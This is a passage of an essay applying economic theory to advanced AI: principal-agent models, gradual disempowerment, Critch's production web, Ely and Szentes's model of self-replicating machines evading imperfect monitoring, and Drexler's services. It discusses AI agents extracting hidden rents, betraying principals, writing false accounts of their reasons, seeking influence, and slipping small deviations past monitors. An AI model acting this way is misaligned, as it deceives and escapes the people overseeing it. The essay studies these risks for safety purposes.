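Byrnes's second complaint is that economists expect markets to settle. He set out the argument a few months earlier in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*. When the population grows, people find new things to do, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a product grows, manufacturers learn to make it more cheaply, so its price falls. AGI is both labour and a product. The first principle implies that the chips and electricity to run it will stay expensive, while the second implies that they will become cheap. If they become cheap, people who compete with AGI for work could earn too little to feed themselves.

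Byrnes concludes that there is no equilibrium, because supply and demand keep raising each other. In the discussion, one reader objected that supply and demand can balance at every moment while both grow. Suppose customers spend $100 billion on 50 billion hours of AI work, at $2 an hour. If spending doubles the next year and the number of hours quadruples, the price falls to $1. If spending doubles but hours grow by only 50%, the price rises to about $2.67. The market clears in both cases, so the reader was right about the word "equilibrium", but Byrnes was right that the price has no natural level to settle at and that neither principle alone can predict it.

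The same reader expected shortages of chips and electricity to slow the process. Byrnes answered that AGI would design its way around them, since human brains show that intelligence can run on sugar, water and oxygen. The brain is evidence of what is physically possible, but it is little evidence of how many years a new kind of chip factory would take to build.

The third complaint is about gross domestic product (GDP). Byrnes argues that if AI becomes very cheap while regulation keeps housing and medicine expensive, GDP may barely change even though daily life has changed. He also shows how arbitrary the accounting can be. A slave owner's spending on food for slaves counts as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the slaves became paid labourers who bought the same food, GDP would rise even though the farm produced no more. The reader disagreed, arguing that an AI that transformed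 many industries would show up in price-adjusted GDP. Both could be right, depending on how much of the economy the changes affect.

Byrnes's fourth complaint, which he considers the most important, is that economics courses teach that trading is better than living in isolation but overlook that a sufficiently strong party may do better still by killing the others and taking what they own. Students therefore learn to ask what AGI will sell and forget to ask whether it will be stronger than people. The welfare theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that all exchange is voluntary. Miller and Drexler made the same assumption when they described markets in which programs are unable to steal. Economic tools can handle theft if the modeller includes it, as Salib and Goldstein did in their game of attack and trade.

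Economists in the discussion were divided. Growiec largely agreed with Byrnes, as did *How Econ 101 makes us blinder*, which argued that two centuries of machines creating jobs had blinded the profession. Others found Byrnes's essay uncharitable and pointed to a growing number of economists who study transformative AI. They thought the real disagreement was about whether AGI will arrive soon. Byrnes admitted that his tone had been too harsh, but replied that many economists never consider AGI possible. His evidence was a few public statements and his own conversations, which can't show how common this is.

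### Agents more capable than their principals

Principal-agent theory looks like a better guide to powerful AI than market theory, because it already deals with agents who know more than their employers and want different things. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it both to relations between people and AI agents and to relations among AI agents. The paper argues that AI researchers have recently given new names to several kinds of deception that economists had already defined.

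A central idea in this literature is the *agency rent*, the extra benefit an agent can extract because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. Suppose a job needs two hours of computing, but the agent asks for six and uses the other four for its own purposes. If the principal can't tell, the agent's rent is four hours. A second agent could offer to do the job in three hours, so competition reduces the rent unless the agents collude.

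The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which AI systems pursue imperfect measures of what people want, some of them seek influence, and people eventually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that this scenario doesn't fit what economists know about agency failures. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their principals whenever they can get away with it, and that Hanson was therefore relying on institutions strong enough to stop them.

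In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature neither supports nor refutes Christiano's scenario. The rents that AI systems collect in that scenario could be quite ordinary. The danger comes later, when the systems use what they have accumulated to gain influence or start a conflict. Agency models measure how much an employee can extract from an employer, but don't cover the harm the employee could later do with those gains.

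The literature is even less informative about sudden accidents. Most models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, but the accidents that worry Bostrom and Yudkowsky happen because the principal doesn't. Carlier and Davidson quote an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could write a model in which the principal overlooks that reaction, but the disaster would then follow directly from the assumption.

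Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the agent reasons better than its principal and consulted several specialists, but found only two papers. Most models also assume that courts will enforce contracts, and small changes in the assumptions can reverse a model's conclusions. Carlier and Davidson still thought new models could help estimate the rents AI agents might extract. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring should raise these rents, while competition among cheap copies should lower them.

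Hanson answered that critics can object to any theory's assumptions, and that people who think AI is radically different should have to argue for it. But an agent far more capable than its principal is already radically different, and hardly any of the models include one. Carlier and Davidson suggested that military security might offer closer parallels, since bodyguards have sometimes killed the rulers they protected.

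### Records and repeatable tests

Other differences make economic reasoning easier to apply to AI systems than to people. A company can keep detailed records of its agents' work, which might help a central planner and can also help an investigator after something goes wrong. The records are less useful for explaining why an agent acted, because what it wrote about its reasons may be incomplete or false. They also belong to whoever runs the agents, so an investigator may need a court order to see a competitor's records of a deal.

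Researchers can rerun a market of AI agents from the same starting point with one thing changed, whereas economists can't rerun the Great Depression with a different central bank. Fish and colleagues ran such an experiment when they replaced an agent's notes and watched its prices. Miller and Drexler also wanted to settle disputes about software markets by experiment. They couldn't tell whether such markets would suffer from monopolies or recessions, so they proposed building some without protection against either and observing the results.

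Their model for such tests was a pair of tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axelrod invited entries, published the results and then invited new entries from people who had studied them. The same simple program won both times. It cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's last move. Because entrants in the second tournament could try to beat the earlier winner, its second victory was much better evidence of its strength than the first.

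Simulations based on the tournaments also show that a repeatable test can mislead if it is stopped too early. When most of the programs never retaliated, programs that cheated them multiplied rapidly. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that cheating works. Later, the cheaters ran out of programs to exploit, and the program that copied its opponent's last move drove them to extinction.

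Because AI systems can be copied, a test of one AI accountant is evidence about every copy with the same instructions and tools, while a reference for one human accountant reveals little about the next applicant. The test results may not hold after the developer updates the model, but the updated model, unlike a new employee, can take the whole test again before it starts work.

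## Whether an economy of AI systems would keep serving people

A test can show whether an AI accountant does its job well, but an economy in which every AI system did its job well might still stop serving people. Economies now serve people largely because companies need workers and customers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and AI systems could reduce that need.

### Why economies serve people at all

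*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly for their own benefit, because customers can pay for it. Most customers can pay because they earn money by working. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

People also influence the economy on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think this matters less than the influence people have simply by being necessary. A government that needs skilled taxpayers has a reason to build schools, even if it cares little about children.

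| What people do | How it makes the economy serve them | What happens if AI systems do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employers have to pay them | Wages may fall too low to live on |
| Own assets | They receive profits and rent | This continues while the law protects property, but many people own little |
| Spend | Companies make what they will buy | This continues only for people with another source of income |
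| Vote | Politicians need their support | They keep the vote, but the government needs them less |
| Refuse | Strikes and disobedience can stop a bad plan | AI workers and soldiers replace those who refuse |

Work and refusal are the most vulnerable, because copying AI systems pushes the price of their labour towards the cost of running them. Ownership is the most durable, but it would protect people very unequally. If half the people in a country owned nothing, and wages fell to zero while the economy grew tenfold, that half would have no income unless owners or the government gave them some.

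### Companies that trade only with each other

Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor of the batteries wants to improve the world, the workers support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football.

The company then replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with an algorithm that runs the business. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each change makes business sense and no machine disobeys its instructions, but eventually the company has no connection with anything a person wants.

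Alexander also imagines a smaller loop in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they could keep expanding without a human customer.

He doubts this would happen except by accident. The first companies must sell to people, the next must sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain should end with a human buyer. Every chain of ownership should likewise end with human investors. But small losses can add up along a long chain. If each of a hundred companies preserved 99% of what its customer really wanted, only about 37% would remain.

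A commenter, Graeme, objected that consumers can't be replaced because there are billions of them, and that even if most people became economically obsolete, millions of very rich owners would remain. This is a good objection to the idea of an economy with no human customers, but such an economy could still fail to serve people who owned nothing.

Andrew Critch (2021) describes a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software that helps managers, then let it do most of the managing. Those that automate less fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

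People get many cheap goods, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find none. The companies deal with each other faster than banks can process payments, so they switch to digital currencies that leave auditors little to examine. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

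Critch tells three versions of the story. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three end the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next.

Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than changing one person's. He therefore wants to weaken the competitive pressure as well as make individual systems safer.

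The story is vague about how the owners lose out. A company whose AI manager followed its shareholders' wishes would still pay them and could buy farmland for them. Competition alone wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose one company reinvests everything and its assets grow by 10% a year, while another pays some of its return to people and its assets grow by 9%. After 50 years, the first is 117 times its original size and the second is 74 times. The second has fallen behind, but its payments to people have also grown to 74 times their original size.

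The story ends in disaster only if something else also happens. For example, the larger companies might seize the smaller ones' property, bid up the price of land and food, or persuade governments to stop protecting people. Boards might also stop supervising their AI managers to act faster, and so fail to notice when the managers no longer followed their wishes.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

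*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could lose political protection along with their wages. It points to *rentier states*, whose governments get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their people. Such governments can ignore most citizens as long as they keep the army and a wealthy elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be able to do the same.

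A government would also depend less on human soldiers and officials. Police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. AI systems could take over those jobs and help the government predict and prevent protests. If AI systems also wrote and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI to tell them what their rights were.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems created and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

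Each of these changes makes it harder to reverse the others. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it. If the government responds to unemployment by paying everyone an income, people are safe from poverty but rely on a government that has less need of them than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the economy to the state.

They distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live better than today but control a shrinking share of what happens, as in the example of the company that grew more slowly. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to obtain food, land or energy. For either to happen, it is enough that companies, officials and consumers keep choosing the cheaper or more capable option, even if no AI system seeks power.

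The evidence from oil states is suggestive but has exceptions. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a government needs its citizens for none of these things.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is doubtful because mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted, or leave companies with too few customers to pay for the next generation of models. The gradual path is therefore most dangerous if people remain comfortable until they have lost the means to object.

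### Machines that make more of themselves

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes present a mathematical model of an economy in which people own everything but end up with nothing. Machines use electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. People own the companies and the electricity, and can unplug any machine. But the software controls how each machine's output is divided between goods and new machines, and it copies itself onto every machine it makes.

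Suppose each machine lasts one round and there are 1 million units of electricity per round. With H million machines, total output is 4H/(H + 1) million units. Each unit of output can become either a machine or a consumer good.

| Machines (millions) | Total output (millions) | Used to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
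| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with 1 million machines, each making one replacement and one consumer good. Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies of itself but only 0.9 consumer goods.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can remove this machine. In the example, electricity and consumer goods each cost 1 per unit. Buyers pay nothing for copies of the faulty machine, so its owner would lose money by spending 1 on electricity to make goods worth 0.9, and therefore unplugs it.

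If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the faulty one gets as much electricity as any other. After 50 rounds it has about 117 descendants, while an ordinary machine still has one. Further errors can produce machines that copy themselves even more. The only stable outcome is the last row of the table, in which 3 million machines do nothing but replace themselves. People still own all the machines and electricity, but both are worthless. No company on its own can do better, because every machine on sale puts all its output into copies.

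Ely and Szentes's main result is that partial information doesn't prevent this. Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and large errors are rarer than small ones. The count they see for an ordinary machine is never above 1.1, so they scrap all the copies from any machine with a higher count.

| Copies a machine makes | Chance that buyers scrap them | Average number that survive |
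|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |

Machines that make far too many copies of themselves die out, but one that makes 1% too many slowly spreads. However accurate the monitoring is, some smaller deviation will escape detection often enough to spread.

The theorem is less alarming because the faults spread slowly. In the example, the faulty machines double about every 140 rounds. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the fastest-spreading fault would take about 14,000 rounds to double. Monitoring ten times as accurate therefore slows the spread about a hundredfold, which gives people far more time to respond. The model doesn't include a government, which could use that time to order a return to an older design, for instance.

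The result also depends on the kind of error. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error changes smoothly with its size, so errors near the limit are very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would scrap an average of 5% of the copies from the 1.01 machine. Only 0.96 copies per machine would survive on average, and the fault would die out.

Real companies can also detect any copying error by comparing a program's code with the original. But if AI systems designed new software instead of copying the old, there would be no original to compare it with. The model is therefore most relevant to automated AI research, where a system that slightly favoured successors like itself could be hard to distinguish from one that was just good at its job.

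### Agent-like behaviour from linked services

Drexler's model of AI services has no central agent that could want to take over, but his 2019 report warns that linked services could together start behaving like an agent, in ways that nobody intended. He sees no sharp line between a system that pursues a goal and one whose reactions were shaped by blind selection.

Suppose a company uses one AI service to set prices, another to choose advertisements and a third to write to politicians. It keeps whichever version of each raises its revenue. After many rounds, the pricing service may favour products that customers find hard to give up, the advertising service may target people who are easily hooked, and the lobbying service may oppose the law that would protect them. The company then behaves like an agent that seeks money and resists interference, although none of the three services has those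 goals.

Drexler recommends that engineers work out how to keep linked services stable and transparent, and that researchers who study agents look for signs that a group of services is starting to act like an agent. He expects particular difficulty if people deliberately build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money.

He lists other dangers that come from what services can do for their customers. A collection of services able to build any AI system could build a dangerous autonomous agent on request. It could help criminals, though it might also help the police catch them. A service that is useful to one person may threaten another's job, privacy or security, which is a political problem even if everyone involved has legitimate aims.

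### What owners, voters and advisers could do

The simplest reply to all these scenarios is that people start out in control. They own the companies, elect the governments and write the laws, including any law that lets AI systems own property. If AI made the American economy ten times as large, a 6% tax on total income would raise as much as Americans earn in wages today. People could therefore live well on a small share of such an economy without putting much strain on it.

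The harder problem is keeping the power to collect that share. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Land remained valuable, but the new wealth came from factories. Stock in today's companies could similarly lose importance if new AI companies overtook them. A broad public fund that kept buying into new companies would avoid this, as long as the government couldn't take the fund back.

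Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may become richer and stronger. They would therefore combine the rules with international agreements and faster, more representative democratic procedures. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

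Drexler is more optimistic about leaders' ability to stay in charge. He accepts that AI will make split-second decisions in missile defence or share trading, because people are too slow. But strategy usually allows time to think. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy includes plans for a very rapid response. If an AI system can make excellent decisions, it can also offer a leader several excellent options. Drexler therefore sees little competitive reason to hand over the final choice, and expects leaders to want to keep it.

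This argument is strong for a president making one large decision, but weaker for a company making a million small ones, because the combined effect of those decisions may matter more than the annual strategy. Leaders also depend on whoever prepares the options they choose from.

Honest AI advisers could help with both problems by telling voters what a law would do, warning shareholders that a company was drifting, and checking the options that other systems proposed. Drexler thinks such advisers, along with security systems with far greater resources than any rogue agent, would leave people much better prepared than in the usual stories of AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues also want AI delegates that represent people faithfully and keep up with automated competitors.

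But recognising a danger isn't always enough to avoid it. Suppose an honest adviser tells a board that automating its last human checks will weaken people's control of the economy. If rivals will automate anyway, the board may still go ahead, because the company would lose customers by refusing and change little else. Advisers would help more if they could arrange and monitor an agreement that bound all the rivals. People would also need to make that agreement while they still had the votes or property to enforce it.

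### Markets and bureaucracies as artificial intelligences

So far the economy has served as a model for AI, but the comparison also works the other way, because people already live with large artificial systems whose decisions nobody fully understands. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that all three reduce a complicated world to simple inputs and look for patterns in them. A market uses prices, a bureaucracy uses forms and a computer uses bits. Each can handle more information than a human mind, but can also be rigid and opaque and miss whatever its inputs omit.

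Governments have learned to correct some of these faults by employing inspectors, auditors and judges to review what markets and bureaucracies do. Danzig thinks this is a better guide to controlling AI than the way engineers approve a new machine, mainly by testing it before release. A junior official passes an exam, then goes through probation, supervision and audits, and gets wider responsibilities only after doing well. An AI system that keeps changing needs similar continuous review.

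In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large AI models to prices, which summarise a great deal of knowledge but leave much out. They think a large AI model does the same with human writing. Such summaries can mislead. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the crisis was building.

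Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are not agents, and that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from real problems. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, traces such talk to 1990s science fiction. But an idea that began in fiction can still be right, and AI models now carry out long tasks as agents. The historical comparison doesn't depend on whether models are agents, since a market can do great harm without being one.

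The history is encouraging, but people had to work for a long time to get deposit insurance, financial regulators and libel law, and these have needed constant revision. Danzig adds that controls on markets and bureaucracies developed over centuries, while AI is spreading much faster. He also expects the most immediate trouble to come from how companies and governments use AI, because it makes these institutions more powerful before anyone has learned to regulate the combination.

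The comparison can also hide the fact that the people who reformed markets could strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve, and that the systems they were reforming could not run without them. Their success is therefore good evidence that people can steer an artificial system that needs them, but much weaker evidence that people can steer one that doesn't.

### The US labour share

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, labour's share of income should be falling. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, a smaller share than around 1970. But the decline began decades before language models, so a low share alone is not evidence that AI is replacing workers.

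The 60% figure in *Gradual Disempowerment* is higher because it comes from a different data series, which also counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for labour.

Labour's share of income can also fall while pay rises. If employees' pay grows by 4% while total income grows by 6%, a share of 50% falls to about 49%. The share alone doesn't show why it fell. AI can increase profits by replacing workers, but also by creating a boom in sales of chips and data centres, which would lower labour's share even if no worker lost a job to AI.

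Rising wages wouldn't settle the matter either. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified path on which wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse shortly before full automation.

They suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and other capital, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the amount these systems spend without supervision. With these figures, people could detect a loss of control even while their incomes were still rising.
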